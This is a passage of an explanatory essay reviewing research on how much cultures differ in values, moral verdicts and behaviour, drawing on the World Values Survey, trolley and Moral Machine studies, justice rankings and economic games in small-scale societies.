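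The correlations are good evidence that groups rank values in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they rate each value as equally important. The average ratings of Schwartz and Bardi's teachers and students correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Teachers gave more weight to tradition and security, and students gave more to hedonism and self-direction.

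Grouping values into types can also hide disagreement. Leila puts honesty above loyalty and Piet does the opposite, which is why they respond differently when a brother asks them to lie about a wallet. But honesty and loyalty are both benevolence values, so a country of people like Leila and a country of people like Piet could have the same benevolence score. A researcher looking only at the ten types would then see perfect agreement on benevolence, the most important type.

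### How much of the variation lies between countries?

Fischer and Schwartz looked at individuals as well as national averages. They used three datasets with different measures of values: the Schwartz Value Survey for 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the Portrait Values Questionnaire for 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey for 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere attached high importance to values associated with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity seemed likely to be a value that people within a culture share and that distinguishes their culture from others, which fits the African exception rather well.

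*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* covers 144,857 workers in 31 language groups. Language group accounted for between 7 and 17 per cent of the variation in their values. No particular percentage would prove that culture determines values, so the researchers used personality as a benchmark, assuming that culture doesn't determine it. Language group accounted for 3 to 12 per cent of the variation in personality, and the figures for values were not significantly higher. A language group can span several countries, but the shares for country are probably similar. Religion is an exception. In the Schwartz Value Survey, country accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how much importance people attach to being devout.

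Surveys that ask about morality more directly produce similar numbers. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, analysed a survey of 50,396 people in 67 countries. It contained four measures:

- moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves, where the between-country share was 12.3 per cent
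- intended giving, or how much of a typical day's income someone would donate to charity, at about 10.7 per cent
- morality as cooperation, or how much importance someone gives to things like helping family and returning favours, at about 9.6 per cent
- the moral circle, or how wide a range of people and other beings someone thinks deserve moral concern, at 4.4 per cent

In the 28 countries with nationally representative samples, the share for moral identity fell to about 8 per cent, while the share for intended giving stayed at about 11 per cent. Intended giving is the measure closest to an act, and it shows no sign of being more uniform across countries than the other measures. But it doesn't measure behaviour, because participants didn't give any money.

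All these shares may be a little low. The statistical models adjusted for national income inequality, which removes some of the difference between countries. Elbæk and colleagues also suspect that using the same kind of self-report for every measure inflated the variation among individuals.

Countries can disagree considerably even when the shares are this small. Suppose answers in two countries of equal size follow bell curves with the same spread, and everyone above the overall mean accepts some practice. If country accounts for 6 per cent of the variation, about 60 per cent of people accept the practice in one country and 40 per cent in the other. At 12 per cent, the split is about 64 to 36. A referendum on the practice would pass in one country and fail in the other, even though nearly all the variation is between people in the same country.

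The same caution applies to measures of overlap. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) argue that psychologists report differences and neglect similarities, and propose calculating the percentage of responses two groups share. They compared groups defined by country, religion, gender, age, education and income on 22 variables from the World Values Survey, including values and moral attitudes. The average overlap was above 90 per cent. On trust in science, for example, Americans and Yemenis overlap by 80 per cent, with Yemenis trusting it more. They are right that a bar chart of the two averages would greatly exaggerate the difference. But the imaginary countries with the 60–40 split would also overlap by 80 per cent. Whether that counts as similar depends on whether the purpose is to guess a stranger's opinion from their nationality or to write a law for both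 countries.

Evidence on moral foundations is thinner. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, gave items from nearly 50 measures to 8,883 people, almost all of them students, in 33 countries that hold about two thirds of the world's population. Countries differed most on religion, family roles and living arrangements, ethnic nationalism, and norms about everyday behaviour. They differed moderately on the moral foundations. Values, which cross-cultural psychologists have studied far more, were not among the topics with the largest differences. However, the study measured each of Schwartz's ten value types with only one item, and single items are noisy. The data also date from 2012, before the revised questionnaire separated the two kinds of fairness.

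### Forty years of divergence

None of these studies shows whether countries' values are becoming more alike. An analysis of the World Values Survey, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, suggests they are becoming less alike. The economist Robin Hanson summarises it in a blog post, *World Value Drift*. Many social scientists used to expect values to converge as trade, television and rising incomes spread Western values.

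The researchers chose 40 items that appeared in all seven waves of the survey. For each item and wave, they calculated every country's average answer, put the averages on a common scale and took the standard deviation across countries. Suppose three countries average 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the justifiability of divorce in one wave, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in a later one. The standard deviation has tripled, so the countries have diverged, although none has become less tolerant of divorce.

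By this measure, countries diverged on 27 of the 40 items. The standard deviation rose by 141 per cent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. Most of the growing gap is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries have tended to become more alike.

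Some countries moved in opposite directions. When interviewers first asked Australians and Pakistanis about obedience, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named it as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent, a much wider gap. More often, perhaps, countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, but Hong Kong's rating ended up close to Canada's from twenty years earlier, so Hong Kong may be following the same path.

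Disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others, with no general trend. So the gaps between countries didn't widen just because people everywhere came to disagree more.

The survey included few countries outside the West in 1981, and adding more varied countries since then could look like divergence. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had taken part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries were further from the global median in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. On the seven items that diverged fastest, most of the divergence came before the fifth wave, in the mid-2000s. The researchers' models suggest that divergence slowed gradually rather than stopping suddenly. Countries are further apart than they were in the 1980s, but it would be a mistake to assume that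 they will keep diverging at the earlier rate.

### From general values to particular acts

The seven items that diverged fastest were the justifiability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and the importance of obedience in children. Six of the seven concern conduct. The values that Schwartz and Bardi found that people rank similarly are far more abstract. People seem to share principles but disagree about specific cases, as Prothro and Grigg's voters did within a single country.

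Recent data seem to support the same conclusion. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) groups questions from the survey's seventh wave by subject. The average between-country share was 31 per cent for questions about sexuality and below 10 per cent for questions about the qualities children should learn.

But those questions differ in subject as well as in abstraction. Religion had a between-country share of 26 per cent, and questions about it can be as general as anything in Schwartz's questionnaires, such as how important religion is in a person's life. Conformity is also an abstract value, and countries differ on it. None of the seven fastest-diverging items is about dishonesty, although the survey asks people to judge cheating on taxes on the same scale as divorce. Vauclair and Fischer (2011), in *Do cultural values predict individuals' moral attitudes?*,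 found that the moral judgements in the survey fall into two groups, one about dishonest or illegal acts and one about personal and sexual matters. They conclude that whether morality looks universal or relative depends on which issues researchers study. So the surveys may show only that countries disagree about sex, death and religion, whether the questions are abstract or specific.

A fairer test would ask the same people about principles and verdicts on the same subject. Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015) come close in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?* They surveyed 1,456 university students in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The students rated the importance of Schwartz's values, then rated from 1 to 5 how wrong suicide, euthanasia, prostitution, divorce and abortion are. To focus on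 the values that bear most on such acts, the researchers scored each student on openness to change (following one's own interests and ideas) minus conservation (tradition, conformity and security).

Their published figures allow estimates of the between-country share at both levels. For the verdicts, it is about 26 per cent. For the values, there are two estimates, because half the students rated one set of value items and half rated another. The share is roughly 14 to 17 per cent with one set and 23 to 26 per cent with the other, depending on the method of calculation. The countries therefore differed more in their verdicts than in their values in one half of the study, and about equally in the other.

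That's a much smaller gap than the one between benevolence and abortion, and some of it may be an artefact. The value scores were fairly unreliable, and random error lowers the between-country share. The Philippines alone accounts for about half of the variation between countries in verdicts. The researchers also picked the eight countries to contrast individualistic and collectivistic cultures, so both shares are probably higher than for eight countries drawn at random. Still, the countries here differ about as much in their verdicts as in their principles, or more.

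The study also gives a hint as to why the differences might grow. Students who favoured openness were more lenient, and so were students in countries with a higher average score for openness, even after the researchers took each student's own values into account. Two students with the same personal values could therefore be expected to judge divorce differently if one lived in Finland and the other in the Philippines. People presumably learn what their neighbours think of divorce itself, as well as how to rank tradition against freedom.

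People in different countries also associate the same value with different behaviours. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked whether students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom differed more in how important they thought values were or in the behaviours they used as examples of them. They found several meaningful differences in the examples, although students within each country also varied a lot. Two people may give helpfulness the same rating while one is thinking of carrying a stranger's shopping and the other of finding a job for a cousin.

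### What questionnaires hide or exaggerate

Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and some prefer the high end of any scale. If these habits are more common in one country than another, they can create a false difference in values or hide a real one. Researchers usually correct for this by centring the scores, which means subtracting an average from them. Schwartz and Bardi did this for whole samples. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring each person's scores in the version of Schwartz's questionnaire used by the European Social Survey. Suppose Leila rates honesty 6, tradition 4 and wealth 2, while Piet rates them 5, 3 and 1. Subtracting each person's own average gives 2, 0 and −2 for both, so they have the same priorities and differ only in how they used the scale.

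Centring makes sense for values because researchers want to know which ones people put first. It makes less sense for verdicts, since a person who calls divorce, abortion and suicide all extremely wrong may simply be strict. So researchers tend to remove differences in overall level from values but leave them in verdicts. That alone could make countries look more divided over verdicts. Vauclair and colleagues found that students who gave higher ratings to values in general also tended to judge the five acts more harshly, which may reflect a habit of agreeing. The correlations were weak, at 0.19 in one half of the study and 0.25 in the other, so such a habit probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

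People may also rate themselves against their neighbours. A woman who returns most of the lost wallets she finds may think of herself as only moderately honest in a town where everyone returns them, but as very honest in a town of thieves. Because each population measures itself by its own standard, such comparisons hide differences between countries and could make stated principles look more alike than they are. They should affect ratings of oneself more than ratings of acts, since someone asked whether divorce is justifiable has less reason to compare herself with her neighbours. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for response styles, and ruled out both as explanations for their results. This is reassuring for research on Schwartz's values, but it leaves open whether either one distorts measures such as moral identity.

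Translation can make countries look more different or more alike than they are. Researchers usually have one person translate the questionnaire and another translate it back, then compare the result with the original. If a word is still stronger in one language, people who read that version will seem to hold different values from everyone else. If a translation is merely confusing, the answers become noisier and the between-country share falls. Schwartz and Bardi's data came from 39 language versions, and they argue that a ranking that survived so many translations can't depend much on particular words. This is a good argument for the common ranking, but it is less helpful for an outlier such as Fiji, where a researcher has to work out whether the people or the wording differed.

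None of these problems easily explains the divergence since 1981, because a country's response style and its translation of "justifiable" probably change slowly. But people may have become more willing to tell an interviewer that they accept homosexuality, so some of the shift in Canada or Australia could come from people who already accepted it in 1981 but didn't feel free to say so until later.

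Many of these studies rely on students and teachers. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* analyses World Values Survey data from 268,992 people in 95 countries. It finds that more educated people are culturally closer to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. A survey of students in Nairobi and Toronto may therefore miss much of the difference between Kenya and Canada. However, Schwartz and Bardi's students agreed with the common ranking no more closely than their representative samples did. The ranking may be too general for education to affect it much, but education could well affect how people judge specific issues such as divorce.

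## How much do cultures differ in their verdicts on particular cases?

When survey respondents are asked how justifiable divorce is, they have to imagine the marriage themselves. Psychologists who study verdicts usually describe a case in more detail, so that people in Lima and Seoul judge the same events. The best-known cases involve runaway trains. Hardly anyone has had to decide whom a train should hit, so these cases are a strange guide to everyday morality. But for the same reason, few people have a local custom to rely on, which makes the cases a fairly good way to test whether people in different countries respond to the same features of an act.

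### Three ways to stop a train

In the Switch case, an empty wagon is rolling towards five people. A man can flip a switch and divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, and they survive only because the wagon hits the person on the side track and stops. In Footbridge, the man is standing on a bridge beside a large person, and he can save the five only by pushing that person into the wagon's path.

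In all three cases, one person dies and five are saved. In Switch the death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In Footbridge the man needs the large person's body to stop the wagon, and he has to use his own strength to kill. Loop falls somewhere between the two, because the man only flips a switch, but many people find it hard to say whether he intends the death or merely foresees it.

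*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyses answers from 70,000 people who were asked, on a website in ten languages, what the man should do in each case. Averaged across the countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

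People in all 42 countries were somewhat less willing to act in Loop than in Switch, even though the two cases involve the same gesture and the same number of deaths. An aversion to pushing people might explain why they prefer Switch to Footbridge, but it can't explain this gap. The gap was similar in size across the countries with the most participants, which suggests that most of the variation elsewhere was noise. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied even among countries with many participants, so Awad and colleagues infer that culture strongly affects how people judge the push.

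The countries ranked the dilemmas in the same order but differed in how acceptable they found each sacrifice. Support for pushing in Footbridge averaged 51 per cent but varied substantially between countries, with the majority in favour in some and opposed in others. Participants in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice someone than those in China or Japan. Researchers have often used these countries to compare East and West, which exaggerates the difference, because the United States is among the Western countries most accepting of sacrifice, and China and Japan are among the least accepting Asian ones.

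Awad and colleagues suspected that acceptance of sacrifice varies between countries partly because of *relational mobility*, the ease with which people form new relationships. In Western studies, people who endorse sacrifice strike others as less trustworthy. Giving that impression is less risky for someone who can easily make new friends than for someone who depends on the same few relationships for life. Across the 23 countries with a measure of relational mobility, higher mobility went with greater acceptance of sacrifice, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. A handful of Asian countries produced most of the pattern, so it needs more testing. If it holds up, some of the difference in acceptance between countries may be about what people feel safe saying, although social pressure could also change what they really think.

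The participants had chosen to visit the website. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73 per cent had been to college. A sample this educated may well understate the differences in level among the general public. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes one of the few studies to look beyond such samples. In that study, Indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good over a rule against harm.

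Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested which features of the dilemma affect people's judgements. They collected data from 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable it was to sacrifice someone. Having to use personal force lowered the ratings by about 0.6 points in the West, 0.9 in the East and 1.1 in the South. People in all three clusters also objected more to killing someone as a means than as a side effect.

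An earlier American experiment had found that using force seems especially bad when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues found clear evidence of this in the West. In the South, the result depended on which participants they included and which story they used, and in the East, their main analysis was inconclusive.

This isn't good evidence of a cultural difference, because the test needed 1,800 people per cluster and had only 690 in the South and 323 in the East. The researchers had excluded 81 per cent of the full sample, largely people who already knew the trolley problem. When they included everyone, they found the compound effect in the East too, but only in the train version. They still couldn't confirm it outside the West in the speedboat version, which was originally written for Americans.

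### Choices that rule out a tie

The website that hosted the three trolley cases was mainly about self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, showed visitors a car that was about to kill one of two groups and asked which outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 accidents. The researchers varied nine things: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. They gathered nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

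Because several features changed at once, the researchers estimated the effect of each by averaging over the others. Participants spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, which is roughly equivalent to choosing the young in three cases out of four. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

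The researchers used a statistical procedure to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories that have been under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the East and strongest in the South, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women.

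The clusters can make countries seem more opposed than they are, because the researchers standardised each preference before grouping the countries. A country with a low score for sparing the young may still spare them most of the time, only less often than other countries do. In nearly all countries, for example, participants preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger in some than in others. As with the trolley cases, countries tended to share the same preferences but differ in how strongly they held them.

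The further a country's answers to the World Values Survey were from American answers, the further its participants' choices tended to be from American choices, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Stated values and verdicts are therefore related, but fairly loosely. Some of the differences may have come from circumstances. Participants in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they were used to seeing people break rules without punishment. That is more like Leila and Piet's disagreement about whether to trust the police with a wallet than a fundamental disagreement.

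Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the game forced people to discriminate, because a participant who thought a car should ignore sex had no way to say so. In samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, they gave some people the original kind of choice and others a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered the third option chose equal treatment.

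In their published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, which made equality sound more attractive. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though most people still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each of the nine features, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most of the strong preferences from the accidents also appeared on the sliders, including the one for the young. The most common setting for sex and fitness was equal treatment. Status was the exception that most supported Bigman and Gray, because users had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but chose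 equal treatment on the slider.

Part of the dispute is about what each side measured. Bigman and Gray asked how cars should treat whole groups, which is closer to asking for a principle, while the original game collected verdicts on individual accidents. People could sincerely endorse equality and still save the executive over the homeless person whenever they have to choose.

Forced choices can also make cultures seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose nearly everyone in two countries thinks that a car should ignore status. If people must choose anyway, those in one country might lean towards saving the doctor and those in the other towards saving the beggar. A researcher would then report a disagreement about something that both countries consider irrelevant. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, so their study can't show how much of the variation between the clusters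 arose this way.

### Do people share verdicts more than reasons?

Toulmin noticed that commissioners on research ethics agreed about cases without agreeing on why. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) ran the most direct experimental test of something similar in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. They asked visitors to a website whether it was permissible to harm one person to save five in four trolley cases. Two were like Switch and Footbridge. The other two had a looping side track with a person on it. In one, the person's body stopped the trolley, and in the other, a heavy object just behind the person did. A little over half of the participants accepted the death when the body stopped the trolley, and about seven in ten did when the object stopped it.

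This pattern fits the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The verdicts varied little with participants' sex, age, education or nationality. But when the researchers asked people why they had judged two cases differently, most did not give a justification that could account for their answers.

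People can sometimes state the principles behind their verdicts. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) examined three principles that seem to guide verdicts: that harming someone is worse than letting harm happen, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm at a distance. Participants generally mentioned the first and third when they explained their verdicts, but not the second. How well people's reasons match their verdicts therefore depends a good deal on which principle a case involves.

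These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that cultures agree more on verdicts than on reasons. A participant who writes "it just felt different" has failed to give a reason, but she hasn't disagreed with anyone else's. Hauser and colleagues judged whether each justification was good enough to explain the verdicts. To support the broader claim, they would also have had to show that justifications differ more between countries than verdicts do. They also say that their finding that nationality made little difference holds only "within the limited range of our sample population".

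Their explanation is that people apply the doctrine of double effect without being aware of it. If that's right, the participants shared a principle as well as a verdict but couldn't state the principle, so a questionnaire about principles would miss some of their agreement.

A better test would collect verdicts and reasons in many societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey that comes closer, although it is more about manners than morals. The researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies and based their main results on 17,288 people in 71 of them. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it is to do things such as argue on a bus or cry at work. Each person rated a random selection of the 150 combinations of 15 behaviours and ten situations.

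Some participants also said whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense. The researchers divided the societies in half by how much weight people gave to protecting individuals compared with values such as loyalty, authority and purity. The two halves gave very similar answers, which correlated across the 150 combinations at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for making no sense. People generally agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar and that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate. The question was about someone else's objection, so the answers aren't quite the participants' own justifications. Still, nothing in them suggests that societies differ more in their reasons than in their verdicts.

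The verdicts were also similar, and the researchers conclude that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. That comparison depends on which situations the survey covers. A survey that covers both shouting at a funeral and talking in a park is bound to find large differences between situations. If it had covered only borderline cases, the differences between societies would have looked larger by comparison. The researchers' estimates also imply that two societies as far apart in their moral priorities as Ethiopia and Sweden would differ by about 0.9 points in their average rating, which is not trivial on a six-point scale.

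Countries have moved apart on divorce and homosexuality since the 1980s, but everyday norms haven't followed that pattern. The researchers compared their results with data from 22 of the same societies about 20 years earlier. Most ratings had changed little, and several of the larger changes went the same way almost everywhere. For instance, crying in public became more acceptable in all 22 societies, and arguing became less acceptable in most.

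### Crimes and accidents

People also agree about some serious wrongs, where more is at stake than in manners. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment the offender deserved. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. It was 0.95 in their first study and 0.88 in a second, online study. Robinson and Kurzban argue that people across cultures share detailed intuitions about violence, theft and fraud. They base the cross-cultural part of this claim on earlier research as well as their own.

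This is agreement about how crimes rank in seriousness. Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, says people may still disagree about the specific sentence, although he thinks a shared ranking leaves limited room for disagreement once everyone has settled on the range of punishments. But societies may choose very different ranges. Two countries can agree that murder is worse than robbery and robbery worse than shoplifting, while one executes murderers and the other sentences them to 15 years.

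Robinson and Kurzban also picked crimes they expected people to agree on. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, quote an admission that the 24 descriptions relied only on "principles that we knew were deeply embedded intuitions of near unanimity". The three critics accept that people everywhere judge wrongdoing through much the same mental processes, but argue that the resulting evaluations vary significantly between cultural groups. The agreement is still informative, because people who all think theft is wrong could have ranked 24 thefts, assaults and frauds very differently. But a list of crimes chosen for being uncontroversial can't show how much people agree about crime in general.

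Even on theft and violence, cultures may disagree about what makes an act bad. Suppose Piet picks up a stranger's wallet from a café table because he thinks it's his own. Many people would hardly blame him. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues tested whether this attitude is universal. They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies: eight small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and two Western societies, one urban and one rural. The stories involved theft, physical harm, poisoning and breaking a food taboo, done either deliberately or by accident.

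People in every society took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account, but how much they did so varied greatly. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and least on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Awad and colleagues note that people in some societies judge certain acts just as harshly when they are accidental as when they are intentional.

Differences like this can change which cases people judge to be worse, as well as how harshly they judge them. A person who cares mainly about intentions may think that stealing a wallet is worse than accidentally contaminating a well, while a person who cares mainly about outcomes will think the reverse. The 42 countries in the trolley study might have agreed less if the cases had included accidents, since the man in the trolley cases always knows what he is doing.

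The disagreement may not be fundamental, though. People on Yasawa traditionally avoid guessing what is in other people's minds. In a later study, Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers first prompted them to think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly instead. Either Yasawans had cared about intentions all along but didn't usually attend to them, or a short exercise can change people's verdicts. Either way, a single round of questions is weak evidence of what a whole society believes.

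### Would people do what they judge to be right?

People often give different answers when asked what is acceptable than when asked what they would do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) describes a study in which 85 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice one person to save five, but only 65 per cent thought it permissible. Presumably the other 20 per cent expected to do something they thought was wrong, or at least couldn't defend.

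Jiang and Harvey asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act, and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting below the acceptability they expected from others, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. The Chinese participants were also less likely than the English to say they would flip the switch. The researchers think the Chinese participants paid more attention to what other people would think, which fits the idea that social risk explains part of the difference in level between the groups. However, all of these answers are predictions about a hypothetical train scenario.

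In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues at Ghent University replaced the train with a choice that participants could believe was real. They showed students two cages, one with a single mouse and the other with five. A machine would soon give the five mice a painful electric shock unless the student pressed a button that sent the shock to the single mouse. The shock was fake, but the students didn't know that. Another group only read about the situation and said what they would do. About 84 per cent of the students facing real mice pressed the button, while 66 per cent of the other group said they would, so those who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely to refuse.

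The students had also answered hypothetical sacrificial dilemmas beforehand. Their answers didn't predict whether they pressed the button, although they partly predicted how students felt and thought about the decision. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas tell researchers little about what people will actually do.

Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied in 2019 that this conclusion overlooked other evidence and misunderstood what trolley dilemmas are for. Psychologists use them mainly to study how people reach moral judgments, and a dilemma can be useful for that without predicting how anyone will behave. That is a reasonable defence of the dilemmas as a research tool, but it doesn't justify treating verdicts as a substitute for behaviour.

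There are other reasons for caution about the mouse experiment. The earlier dilemmas were mostly about killing people, and someone who would never push a man off a bridge may be willing to shock a mouse. Each student also made only one real choice, and so few refused that there wasn't much variation to predict. The comparison between students who faced real mice and those who imagined them is more convincing, because both groups faced the same choice. But all the students came from one Belgian university. If people everywhere become more willing to act when a choice is real, the differences between countries could stay the same.

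In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (2014), Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford gave British and Chinese participants a laboratory trolley problem with real economic losses. The Chinese participants were less likely to say that it was right to sacrifice one person's interests for those of five others, and less willing to do it. In a second experiment with imaginary cases, the difference between the groups was larger when the harm was less serious than death. In the laboratory experiment, the cultural difference in verdicts persisted when people had to act, though two samples can't show whether this holds worldwide.

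## How much do cultures differ when real money is at stake?

Gold, Colman and Pulford compared two countries in one laboratory. Economists and anthropologists have run games with real money in many more places, including villages of foragers and herders that questionnaires rarely reach. These games measure behaviour, so researchers don't have to rely on players' own accounts of how generous they are. Researchers still have to interpret that behaviour, because people can give away money for quite different reasons.

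### Four games

In the Dictator Game, where the recipient has no say, Leila might get $10 and give Piet $3. Fear of his reaction can't explain the gift, so researchers usually treat it as a sign of altruism. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, the average gift was about 28 per cent of the total.

The Ultimatum Game adds a rule that lets Piet refuse Leila's offer. If she offers $3 and he accepts, he gets $3 and she keeps the rest. If he refuses, they both get nothing. People typically offer about 40 per cent and often reject offers below 20 per cent, according to *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* (Jiao and Zhao, 2023). If Piet cared only about money, he would accept one cent, and if Leila knew this, she would offer one cent. Researchers take a rejection as evidence that someone objects to unfairness enough to give up money. Offers are harder to interpret, since Leila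 may offer $4 because she thinks it's fair or because she expects Piet to turn down $2.

A public goods game tests whether people will do their share in a group. In a common version, each of four players gets 20 tokens, which are worth real money, and can keep them or put them in a shared pot. For every token in the pot, the experimenter pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. Everyone finishes with 32 tokens if they all contribute everything, but with only 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one she contributes, so she always earns more by keeping it. If she contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, she finishes with 44 tokens and they finish with 24 each. Researchers treat contributions as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

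The Third-Party Punishment Game adds a witness to the Dictator Game. Suppose Leila has $100 and gives Piet $10. The witness, who has $50, can spend $10 to take $30 away from Leila. If the witness does this, Leila finishes with $60, Piet with $10 and the witness with $40. The witness gains nothing by punishing Leila, so the choice suggests that the witness thinks people should enforce fair sharing even when they aren't the victims.

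The same act can come from different principles, though. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, describe a player who likes money but dislikes straying from the split she considers fair. If no money is lost in the transfer, she values an outcome at

own income − β × (own income − fair income)² ÷ (2 × total)

where β is the weight she gives to fairness. It follows that she will keep her fair income plus the total divided by β. Suppose Leila is dividing $10, thinks $5 is her fair share and has a β of 5. She keeps 5 + 10 ÷ 5, or $7. Piet thinks that whoever holds the money may fairly keep $6, but he has a β of 10, so he keeps 6 + 10 ÷ 10, which is also $7. They behave identically and disagree about what is fair. By the same reasoning, two players who agree about what is fair can give different amounts because one of them cares less about it.

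### Villages and students

In the 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the Ultimatum Game with the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. They made low offers and hardly ever rejected one. Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists then ran the game in other small-scale societies. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reports results from 15 societies. Mean offers ranged from 26 per cent of the stake among the Machiguenga to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village, compared with a usual mean of about 44 per cent in industrial societies.

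Responders varied too. About three quarters of the Machiguenga offers were below 30 per cent, and responders rejected just one. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, also made low offers but rejected many of them. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people turned down offers of more than half.

None of the 15 societies behaved as if people cared only about their own money. The societies differed in how far they departed from selfishness, and players' individual characteristics, such as age or wealth, did little to predict this. Two features of the societies predicted it better: how much people bought and sold in markets, and how much their livelihood depended on cooperating with people outside the family. Lamalera's whalers need large crews and have detailed rules for dividing a whale, while a Machiguenga family can manage largely by itself. Together, the two features accounted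 for 68 per cent of the variation in mean offers between groups, though with so few groups, chance may have inflated that figure. Henrich and colleagues published a fuller account in 2005, including how players understood the games.

For a second round of experiments, the team standardised its methods and added the Dictator and Third-Party Punishment Games. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) covers 1,762 adults in 15 populations. In all of them, people became more willing to punish as the split became more unequal, but the amount of punishment varied a great deal. The Gusii of Kenya, for example, punished far more readily than the Tsimane of Bolivia. The trolley cases showed the same pattern of broad agreement on the ranking and disagreement on the level. Populations that punished more also tended to give more in the Dictator Game.

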